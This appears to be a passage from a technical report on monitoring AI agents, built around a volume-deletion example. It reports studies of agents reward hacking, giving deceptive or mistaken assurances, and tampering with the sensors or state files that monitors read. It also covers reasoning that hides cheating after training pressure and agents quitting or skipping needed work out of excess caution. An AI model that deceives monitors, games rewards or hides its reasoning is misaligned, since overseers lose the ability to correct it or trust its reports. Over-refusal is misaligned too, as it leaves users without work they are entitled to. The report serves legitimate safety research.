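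Penalties do not avoid this problem, because someone must still decide to assign 1,000 units to losing production data and 5 to a needless block. With a bound, a company can at least start from how often it could tolerate a disaster. If it runs 1,000 sessions a year and each uses its full 1%, it should expect about ten disasters a year. To expect only one every ten years, it would need a bound of 0.01% per session. A deletion with a 0.40% risk would then exceed the bound, and the monitor would need five more independent clean readings before it could allow even one deletion.

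### Use with language-model agents

No published system appears to monitor a language-model agent with a chance-constrained POMDP planner of this kind, although the search behind that statement was limited. Several recent designs use parts of the approach:

- *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) models an agent and its surroundings as a POMDP and defines failure by its effect on the world, such as what a purchase does to the user's bank balance. Its monitor acts as a safety filter on the agent's actions.
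- *DreamGuard* (2026) keeps a learned summary of the trajectory and scores both the immediate danger of an action and the risk accumulated so far. It can let an action pass, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or the accumulated risk is high.
- *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares the estimated tail risk of each step with what remains of a budget. If the step fits, it goes ahead. If it would use up the budget exactly, the agent takes it and then stops. If it would exceed the budget, the system looks for a different action and checks that one.
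- *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) borrows methods from constrained POMDPs to study which safety policies a monitor can enforce and how much usefulness it must give up to do so.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* comes closest to the session budget, but its remaining allowance is only as reliable as its risk estimates. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists probabilistic limits on agents' violations as a research gap. Its example is a rule that the probability of an agent reading data without first authenticating must stay below 1%. None of the studies it included had used the standard tools to check an agent's plans against such probabilistic rules. The survey suggests extending *ProbGuard*, which already learns transition probabilities from recorded runs.

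## When should a monitor look or ask before it decides?

If there is a 2% chance that volume V holds production data, a monitor that can only allow or block the deletion must either risk the data or accept a 98% chance of stopping useful work. But a monitor can often take an *information-gathering action* first, which is a step meant mainly to learn the state, such as a read-only query, a trial run or a question to the user. These steps take time or attention, so the monitor needs a way to tell when one is worthwhile.

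### Paying to listen

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrated planning under uncertainty with the tiger problem, which Chattopadhayay and Halder later used to test their belief engine. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the player starts with no idea which. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. Before choosing, the player can listen for the tiger, which loses 1 point each time and gives the correct location 85% of the time.

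If the player has one game and can also leave with nothing, opening a door is worthwhile only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 100/110, or about 91%. The player can keep listening until the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by a set number. The results below include the penalty for listening.

| Lead required before opening | Chance of opening the safe door | Average number of listens | Average result |
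|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 |

The best player stops at a lead of 3, because further listening would lose more than it gains. A player who considers only one listen at a time would never start, because a single sound raises the chance of safety to only 85%. That is too low to open a door, so the player would walk away whatever the sound was. The same is true of the tool outputs in the running example, so a monitor may have to judge a series of checks together.

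### Why some planners never pay to learn

Planning over beliefs is slow, so some planners use a shortcut called QMDP. It calculates the value of each action as if the state became visible immediately afterwards, and averages the results over the current belief:

Q(b, a) = sum over all s of b(s) × Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting with full knowledge of the state. QMDP assumes that the monitor will have this knowledge after any action, so it assigns no value to the information an action provides.

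In the tiger problem, a QMDP planner listens only because listening postpones the choice of door. It values listening at −1 + 10 = 9 points whatever its belief, and it would give the same value to a silent pause with the same one-point penalty. If the pause had no penalty, the planner would value it at 10 and choose it over listening. Its belief would not change during the pause, so it would keep pausing forever. A monitor built this way would never make a query if holding the call for a moment had a smaller penalty.

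### What a query about volume V is worth

The *value of information* is the amount by which an observation is expected to reduce the loss from the decision that follows. Ronald Howard gave the idea its name in decision theory in 1966. Let L(b) be the lowest expected loss available under belief b, and b_o the belief after observation o. Then:

value of information = L(b) − sum over all o of P(o) × L(b_o)

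The monitor should make an observation if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the time and resources the observation takes. If the monitor would make the same decision whatever the result, the observation has no value.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a read-only query costs 1 unit. It detects production data 95% of the time when V holds some, and raises a false alarm 1% of the time when V holds none.

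| Query result | Probability | Belief afterwards | Decision | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production data found | 2.9% | 66% | Block | 0.05 |
| None found | 97.1% | 0.10% | Allow | 1.00 |

Running the query first reduces the expected loss to 1.05 units, or about 2.05 when the loss from running the query is included, compared with 4.9 for blocking every call. The query would be worth running as long as it added no more than about 3.85 units of loss. Even a perfect query would reduce the expected loss by only 4.9 units.

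The query's value depends far more on its detection rate than on its false-alarm rate. If the query found production data less than about 76% of the time when it was present, a clean result would still leave the belief above the 0.5% threshold. The monitor would block the call either way, so the query would be worthless. If the false-alarm rate rose to 20% instead, the query would still be worth 2.9 units.

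For this query and the loss from running it, the monitor should allow the call if its belief is below 0.11%, block it if the belief is above 7.2%, and run the query in between. After two clean readings in the log, running the query first reduces the expected loss from 4.0 units to about 1.25. After a single warning, the belief is 10.9% and even a clean result would leave it at 0.61%, so the monitor should block the call without running the query.

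### A person's approval as evidence

A monitor that escalates to a person can treat the answer as a sensor reading. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose the person approving the deletion of V does equally well and never blocks a safe call. After an approval, the belief is:

0.02 × 0.864 / (0.02 × 0.864 + 0.98 × 1) = 1.7%

The approval lowers the belief only from 2% to 1.7%, still more than three times the threshold. The monitor should block the call even if the person approves it, so asking has no value. Allowing every approved call would lose 17.3 units per call on average, compared with 4.9 for blocking them all.

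The zero false-block rate is an assumption, because Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands. It favours the testers, since an approval is weaker evidence of safety when it comes from someone who also refuses some safe commands. If they refused 3% of safe commands, the probability of danger after an approval would be about 1.8%. The assumption matters much more for a refusal, which would prove danger if the testers never refused safe commands but would mean only an 8% chance of danger if they refused 3% of them.

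People do refuse safe requests. According to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players of an approval game blocked a routine command that clears old build output 45% of the time. People looking for threats in a game may be more suspicious than people at work, but Hossain and colleagues also recorded refusals of harmless requests in their study of 80 volunteers. Applied to volume V, their error rates give these beliefs:

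| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Belief after approval | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.2% | 16 seconds |
| Full log of earlier events | 67.5% | 12.5% | 0.75% | 39 seconds |
| Log reorganised around the combined effect | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.57% | 33 seconds |

Better evidence makes an approval far more informative, but even the best interface leaves the belief slightly above the threshold. The study had only 120 unsafe requests per interface, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. Half of the study's requests were unsafe, and people would probably be less alert if only one in fifty were.

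All these rates come from reviewers who had some way to recognise the danger. Approval from a person who sees only "delete volume V" would leave the belief at 2%.

### Teaching a monitor when to ask

A monitor with a query available should allow, look or block, depending on its belief. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a small guard model to make a similar choice between executing an action, asking the user and refusing. They ran agents on real business software, such as a ticketing system and a medical records system, filled with invented data. Two language models labelled each proposed action, and the researchers settled disagreements. They added examples from five existing benchmarks and tested the guard on 1,436 actions:

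| Model | Correct decisions | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry | 91.0% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7% | 13.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8% | 8.3% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.6% | 3.7% | 57.8% |

Part of this lead comes from learning the labelling rules, which the other models had not trained on. The gap was smaller on an email service left out of the training, where Safety Sentry scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. Safety Sentry also asked unnecessarily in 16.5% of cases there. It was much better than the other models at adapting to individual users. When a note about the user's preferences changed the correct decision, Safety Sentry was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

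The test compares decisions with labels and does not include the user's answers, so it can't show whether asking led to better outcomes. Some questions may also be unnecessary. The labelling rules call for a question when an action depends on something nobody has checked, such as closing a ticket that the agent presumes is resolved. A monitor that could read the ticket could check this without asking anyone.

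*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses a more explicit test for when to ask. Its guard checks whether the agent's choice of tool and each of the tool's settings can be traced to the user's request, the tool's documentation or earlier results. It then checks whether the request has only one plausible reading. If a user says only to "handle" some payment requests, the agent could pay them or reject them, so the guard stops the agent and can ask which the user meant. Compared with simply asking a model for a verdict, the guard reduced errors on unwanted actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark. On another, errors fell from 32.4% to 18.7%, and interruptions of runs that completed their task fell from 31.2% to 13.0%.

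### Choosing what to ask

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a model to choose its questions by how much the answers reveal. Their measure, *expected information gain*, is the average reduction in uncertainty about the user's goal:

expected information gain = H(G) − average over answers A of H(G | A)

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, and G is the goal. Calculating this for every possible goal and answer would take too long, so during training Deng and colleagues had a simulated user answer each question. They rewarded the model according to how much the answer raised the probability the model gave to the true goal. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions; otherwise, the model could have earned rewards for vague ones.

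The tests used simulated customer-service tasks in retail and air travel. The agent's average success rate rose from 15.4% without questions to 17.8% when the trained model asked an average of 1.3 questions per task. Without the training, the same small model asked 4.2 questions per task, and the success rate was 14.9%. The gain is modest, but the comparison suggests that which questions the model asks matters more than how many.

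Information gain, unlike the value of information, ignores losses. Learning for certain whether V holds production data would remove only 0.14 bits of uncertainty, because the monitor is already 98% sure. Learning which of two equally likely colleagues created V would remove a full bit, so a monitor that chose questions by information gain alone would ask about the colleague. But that answer is worth nothing unless the creator's identity affects whether the deletion is acceptable, while learning whether V holds production data is worth 4.9 units.

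Deng and colleagues' model also generates its questions after a tool call has returned a result. That can help an agent recover from a failed search, but it is too late to prevent a deletion.

### Choosing what to check

In *StateWise*, Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry notes from one task to the next, and built a system that looks for facts that could change an agent's action. For example, an agent may propose a force push to a code branch because its notes list the branch as unprotected, although someone has since protected it.

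Before an action with outside effects, StateWise removes or changes one note at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that note. StateWise then looks for evidence that the note is still true, using read-only checks for facts a program can observe and asking the developer about preferences and intentions. It corrects any wrong notes and has the agent make a new plan, which it checks before letting the agent act. If it can't settle a necessary fact, it stops. In the branch example, the agent opens a request for others to review its changes instead of forcing them through.

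Peng and colleagues tested this on 150 coding tasks, 25 of which required the agent to stop:

| Condition | Correct and safe outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct note | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong note | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Note removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong note, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Requiring approval for the proposed action also prevented every unsafe action, but the agents then completed only 23.2% of the tasks that required an action. On a similar set of cases, Peng and colleagues told the agents to inspect the current workspace and refresh their information. The agents did so in 105 of 150 runs, but only 42.0% of the 150 runs ended correctly and 15.3% included an unsafe action. With StateWise, 88.7% of runs on the same set ended correctly. A general instruction to look was much less effective than checking the particular facts on which the action depended.

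The experiments used simulated developers who could answer the questions, and each case contained one faulty note. StateWise also needs someone to specify which facts each kind of action may depend on and how to check them. For volume V, someone would have to tell the system in advance that a deletion depends on the volume's contents and give it a query that can read them.

### Looking without acting on the result

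An agent may check the facts and then ignore them. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 bug reports about problems that someone had already fixed. The right response was to leave the working code alone, but the agents made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the instructions for two models. The table shows how often each correctly made no change:

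| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug first | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or make no change | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling the agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the instruction also said they could leave the code unchanged. This fits the definition of the value of information, because a test has no value to an agent that will edit the code whatever the result. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to think made no significant difference.

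But with the better instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left code with a faulty or partial fix unchanged in 81.3% of cases, up from 70.7% with the bug report only. Permission to do nothing had made the agent less likely to act, whether or not the code needed a change.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, found a similar problem when agents needed outside help. Across 19,371 runs with eight models, they added obstacles that the agents could not remove themselves. In nearly every run that needed help, the agent collected enough evidence to show it, yet 34.0% of these runs continued until their budget ran out. Giving the agents a tool for requesting help cut this to 6.7%.

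Quitting a task can also be better than guessing. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents on 144 simulated tasks with vague instructions and possible serious consequences, such as transferring money or unlocking a door. A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the agents they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them they must quit if they could not rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

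The averages obscure large differences between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks and its safety score more than doubled, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter instruction. All the tasks were risky by design, so the small loss of helpfulness does not show how often such agents would abandon ordinary work. Quitting also doesn't resolve the uncertainty. An agent that quits the cleanup because it doesn't know what V contains has protected the data, but someone still has to find out whether the volume can be deleted.

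### When looking or asking fails

A check can cause harm. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends that checks only read the state, so that repeating them is safe, but it can be hard to tell whether a command only reads. Zhong and colleagues describe a project in which a routine build command runs a malicious component that reads the user's login key and changes the user's settings. An agent that built the project to see whether it was safe would trigger the attack, unless it used a sealed container like Caper's. Even a query that only reads could copy customer records into the agent's transcript. In the running example, the query's net gain is 2.85 units, so it stops being worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.29% chance of causing a 1,000-unit loss.

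A correct result can also go out of date before the action runs. Suppose again that a nightly job copies production data into 0.2% of staging volumes. After a clean query, the belief that a volume holds production data is 0.10%. It rises to about 0.30% after one night and 0.50% after two, which is just above the threshold, so the monitor has to repeat the query. It is safest to run the check immediately before the deletion and prevent other programs from changing the volume in between. The request can change as well, so Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if its details differ from those the reviewer approved.

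Some systems take time to show recent changes, so a check made too early may describe the old state. *Verified Tool Calls* therefore lets a check return "unknown" as well as true or false. A monitor should not treat "unknown" as safe. For example, if queries time out more often on large production volumes than on small staging ones, a timeout is weak evidence of danger.

Questions to people become less useful as they become more frequent. Dhanorkar et al. (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, cite research showing that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Anthropic's testers also blocked less as their sessions went on. If they never refused safe calls, an approval would lower the belief about V to 1.7% at the start of a session but only to 1.9% after 50 requests. Users also avoid the questions. Anthropic reports that 62% had either used a mode that skips permission requests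 or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips requests. A monitor deciding whether to ask should therefore consider how the question will affect the answers to later ones. None of the experiments on agents that ask questions measured this effect.

Finally, the person may not know the answer. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their study of file damage that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to files. A user can usually say whether they meant "clean up" to include a colleague's volumes, but may only be guessing about what V contains. The Railway customer with two attached volumes had already chosen the wrong one, and would probably have said yes if a monitor had asked them to confirm the deletion. A list of the files on that volume would have been more useful than another request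 for confirmation.

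## Can the agent itself tell the monitor what is hidden?

The agent that wants to delete volume V has often seen things the user and monitor have not. It may have listed the volume's files earlier in the session, and only its own processing could show why it wants to delete the volume. The simplest way to get this information is to ask the agent or read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Researchers have also tried to read an agent's state from the activations inside its network.

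### What an assurance is worth

A monitor can treat the agent's statements like any other observation, by considering how often the agent would make them in each state. Suppose the agent says "I checked, this is staging only" in 95% of the cases where V holds only staging data. It also says so in 80% of the cases where V holds production data, because it looked in the wrong place and is sincerely mistaken. After hearing the statement, the monitor's belief is:

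0.02 × 0.80 / (0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.95) = 1.7%

The monitor should still block the call. This assurance would bring the monitor's belief that the call is dangerous below the 0.5% threshold only if the agent gave it in fewer than about 23% of dangerous cases. The absence of the assurance is more informative, because it raises the belief to 7.5%.

If a deceptive agent gave the assurance in every dangerous case, hearing it would slightly raise the monitor's estimate of the probability of danger, to 2.1%. For a single decision, the monitor needs only these frequencies and need not know whether the agent is lying or mistaken. The difference matters over many decisions, because a deceptive agent can change its answers once it learns which ones succeed.

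An agent's assurance is more useful if the agent names the query it ran, because a monitor with access to the trajectory can then look up the output. The monitor can rely on that output instead of the agent's word, much as if it had run an independent query. The PocketOS agent's explanation of itself included nothing of this kind to check.

### Recognising a risk and taking it anyway

An agent's actions can also be a poor guide to what it would say if someone asked. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, collected 328 recorded runs in which an agent using simulated tools had done something risky. In one such situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they are important. Tang and colleagues gave language models three tests based on each run:

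| Test | What the model had to do | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Say whether a short description of the action is risky | Over 98% |
| Identification | Say whether the full record of the run is risky | 78.2% |
| Execution | Continue the run safely from just before the risky step | 13.3% |

The tests' design exaggerates the gap. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed the first two tests perfectly. The tests also used runs in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed the third test only if a language-model judge gave it the highest safety score. Still, the same models that called an action risky in most of the records took risky actions when placed in the same situations.

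To use this gap, Tang and colleagues gave each agent a separate verifier, running on the same model, that criticised proposed actions and sent risky ones back for revision. Another step first rewrote the run as a short general description, the form in which models recognised risks best. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the execution test was 14% with no safety instructions, 45% with safety instructions in the prompt, and 69% with the verifier. Pass rates with the verifier ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-70B to 80% for Claude 3.5.

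All the cases were risky, so we can't tell from them how many harmless actions the verifier would reject. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Among those tested, the gap between identifying risks and avoiding them was no smaller in the more capable models.

A verifier like this could flag that the agent never checked what V contains, which would be a useful reason to run a query. But the verifier works from the same record as the agent, so it cannot supply V's contents if the record doesn't include them.

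### When every reading looks normal

An agent might also know that something is wrong while every reading the monitor receives looks normal. The Alignment Research Center has worked on getting systems to report such facts, a problem called *eliciting latent knowledge*. The standard example of this problem is a system that chooses actions by predicting what sensors will show. If it is easier to make the sensors show a good result than to achieve one, the system may tamper with them.

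Software agents can affect a monitor's readings without intending to deceive anyone. In the tests by Ji, Li and colleagues, agents that lacked the usual tool often edited the files that recorded the system's state. A monitor that looked up V's status in such a file might be reading something the agent had written.

Training an agent to answer questions may not solve the problem. Suppose developers ask it whether various volumes hold production data and grade its answers against an inventory. Training could produce a model that answers from its own information, or one that gives the answers a grader would believe from reading the inventory. The two models give the same answers when the inventory is right, but when it is wrong and the graders don't realise it, they mark the honest answer as a mistake. The graders also face perceptual aliasing, and more examples graded in the same way would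 not help them tell the two models apart.

ARC hopes that the two cases differ inside the system even if the readings match. A predictor forecasts consistent readings in the normal case because the sensors reflect a consistent world, and in the other case because someone has faked them convincingly. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses an example from number theory to explain why such a difference might be hard to find.

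The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a smaller number a, raises it to the power n and divides the result by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few other numbers, the smallest of which is 561, or 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who knew only this test could repeat it with every possible a and still take 561 for a prime. Searching makes this mistake more likely. Someone who looks for a number that passes the test and also has a property that is rare among primes may well find one of these non-primes. A system that searches for actions with readings that look good could arrive at tampering in the same way.

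A stronger test can show that 561 is not prime. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave a remainder of 1. The number always contained this information, but the Fermat test did not use it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found a stronger one, and ARC knows of no obvious way to derive the stronger test from it automatically.

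ARC's preferred plan is to show that sufficiently different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. Its post reports no known counterexample, but gives only about a 20% chance, as a personal guess, that a formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, rewarding honest answers or inspecting the network could fail too, because there might be no efficient test for either method to find. The post also considers three alternatives:

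- **Make tampering harder than the task.** Developers could add redundant sensors and study how each can fail. ARC worries that safety would then depend on the defenders keeping their advantage over systems that would tamper if they could.
- **Detect deliberate tampering.** Developers could make the sensors robust enough that random actions would not corrupt them, then look for signs that the system is trying to do so.
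- **Check whether the system knows.** Researchers could define what it means for a system not to know which case it is in, then rely on it only where they can confirm that it does know.

These are research directions, and none yet gives a monitor a procedure to run on volume V. The first is closest to ordinary engineering, such as keeping logs where the agent cannot write to them. The system-call records that King and colleagues studied need the same protection.

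### Reading risk from internal activations

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Developers can train probes on these activations to estimate whether the agent is about to do something risky. Sobotka and colleagues used similar probes on game-playing models. This method doesn't depend on what the agent reports, but it requires access to the model's internals.

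Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, tested such a signal for reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward without doing the intended task. They fine-tuned open models on harmless examples, reward-hacking examples, or mixtures of the two. The models then did simulated household tasks with added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. A probe scored the agent's activations for signs of reward hacking while it reasoned about each step.

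Wilhelm and Kao argue that a high probe score describes the agent's general tendency and does not mean the agent is about to cheat. Their main evidence is a comparison of versions of the model Qwen. The version trained only on reward hacking had the highest average score, 0.97 out of 1, but only 1.9% of its actions were exploits. A version trained on a mixture scored 0.89, and 45.0% of its actions were exploits. The probe had learned to tell a harmlessly trained model from a reward-hacking one, which may be why its scores reflected a model's training better than the model's next action.

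They also tested how well different signals predicted the next action. The first measure below is the gain in average precision over a random ranking. The second is the share of bad actions or exploits caught by flagging the 20% of steps the predictor rated riskiest. Random flagging would catch about 20%.

| Signals used | Any bad action: gain | Any bad action: caught | Exploit: gain | Exploit: caught |
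|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation score | +0.020 | 19.7% | +0.109 | 67.9% |
| Activation score, uncertainty and context | +0.164 | 30.6% | +0.111 | 60.3% |

Uncertainty here means how evenly the model spread its probability over possible next words. The context included the step number, the previous action and how much reasoning the model could do. For bad actions in general, the activation score was almost useless alone, and the other signals helped a lot. But bad actions included invalid or counterproductive moves that had little to do with cheating. For exploits, the activation score accounted for most of the performance, and adding only uncertainty gave the largest gain (+0.131). The case for calibrating the activation score to its context is therefore weaker for exploits than for bad actions in general.

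Even for exploits, the signal would be too weak to rely on alone. Exploits made up only 2.5% of the steps, so if a monitor flagged the fifth of steps it rated riskiest, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. If an equally good signal existed for production data in V, the absence of a flag would lower the monitor's estimated probability of production data from 2% to about 0.8%, which is still above the threshold.

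Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, trained probes to predict whether an agent needed a tool and whether its next call would be low, medium or high risk. The risk probe was less accurate than the tool-need probe and depended more on the setting. It was also trained on keyword-based labels, which marked most read-only lookups as low risk and actions such as logging in or sending messages as high risk. A monitor can usually see the type of action from the call itself. The labels would not distinguish deleting a volume that held production data from deleting one that did not.

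Internal signals also cannot reveal facts that never reached the agent. If the agent has not seen what V contains, its activations encode at most a guess. A probe might still distinguish an agent that has seen the contents from one that is guessing, which would help a monitor decide whether to run a query.

### How informative is written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act, and this can reveal intentions that their actions don't. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) reports that GPT-4o, reading the reasoning of a stronger model, detected cheating on coding tasks far better than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. But Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this evidence is imperfect and may be fragile. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*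 (2025) describes one imperfection, which is that models sometimes leave part of their thinking out of the reasoning they write.

Training can make a model's reasoning less informative. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that put direct pressure on the model's chain of thought. During the run, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

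A monitor that counted suspicious words would have reported a sharp fall in cheating. If written reasoning revealed the danger to V at the same rates and never raised a false alarm, reasoning without a warning would lower the monitor's belief from 2% to 0.23% before this training, but only to 0.74% after it. The monitor would be right to allow the deletion before the training but not after it, even though it would have read the same text.

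This small run did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacks stayed about equally frequent throughout. This is good evidence that the direct pressure caused the change.

Reasoning can also become less informative without any such pressure, if models no longer need to write it or learn to control what it contains. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a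 previous limit of about 6 minutes.

Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they don't measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

In March 2026, OpenAI still treated models' poor control over their reasoning as a reassuring limitation in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. By November, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The paper found that models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can improve their control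 over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how much a monitor can learn. Newer models do not always have more control. Cheng pointed out in October that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of it than any current model, which nobody had noticed because the test did not exist when the model came out.

For volume V, whether the agent writes down its reasoning depends as much on the length of the task as on the model. An agent that spends hours migrating a database probably has to write out much of its plan, and a monitor can check that plan for steps that endanger production data. Deleting one volume takes a single call and little reasoning, so even an older model could decide to do it without writing anything about what the volume contains.
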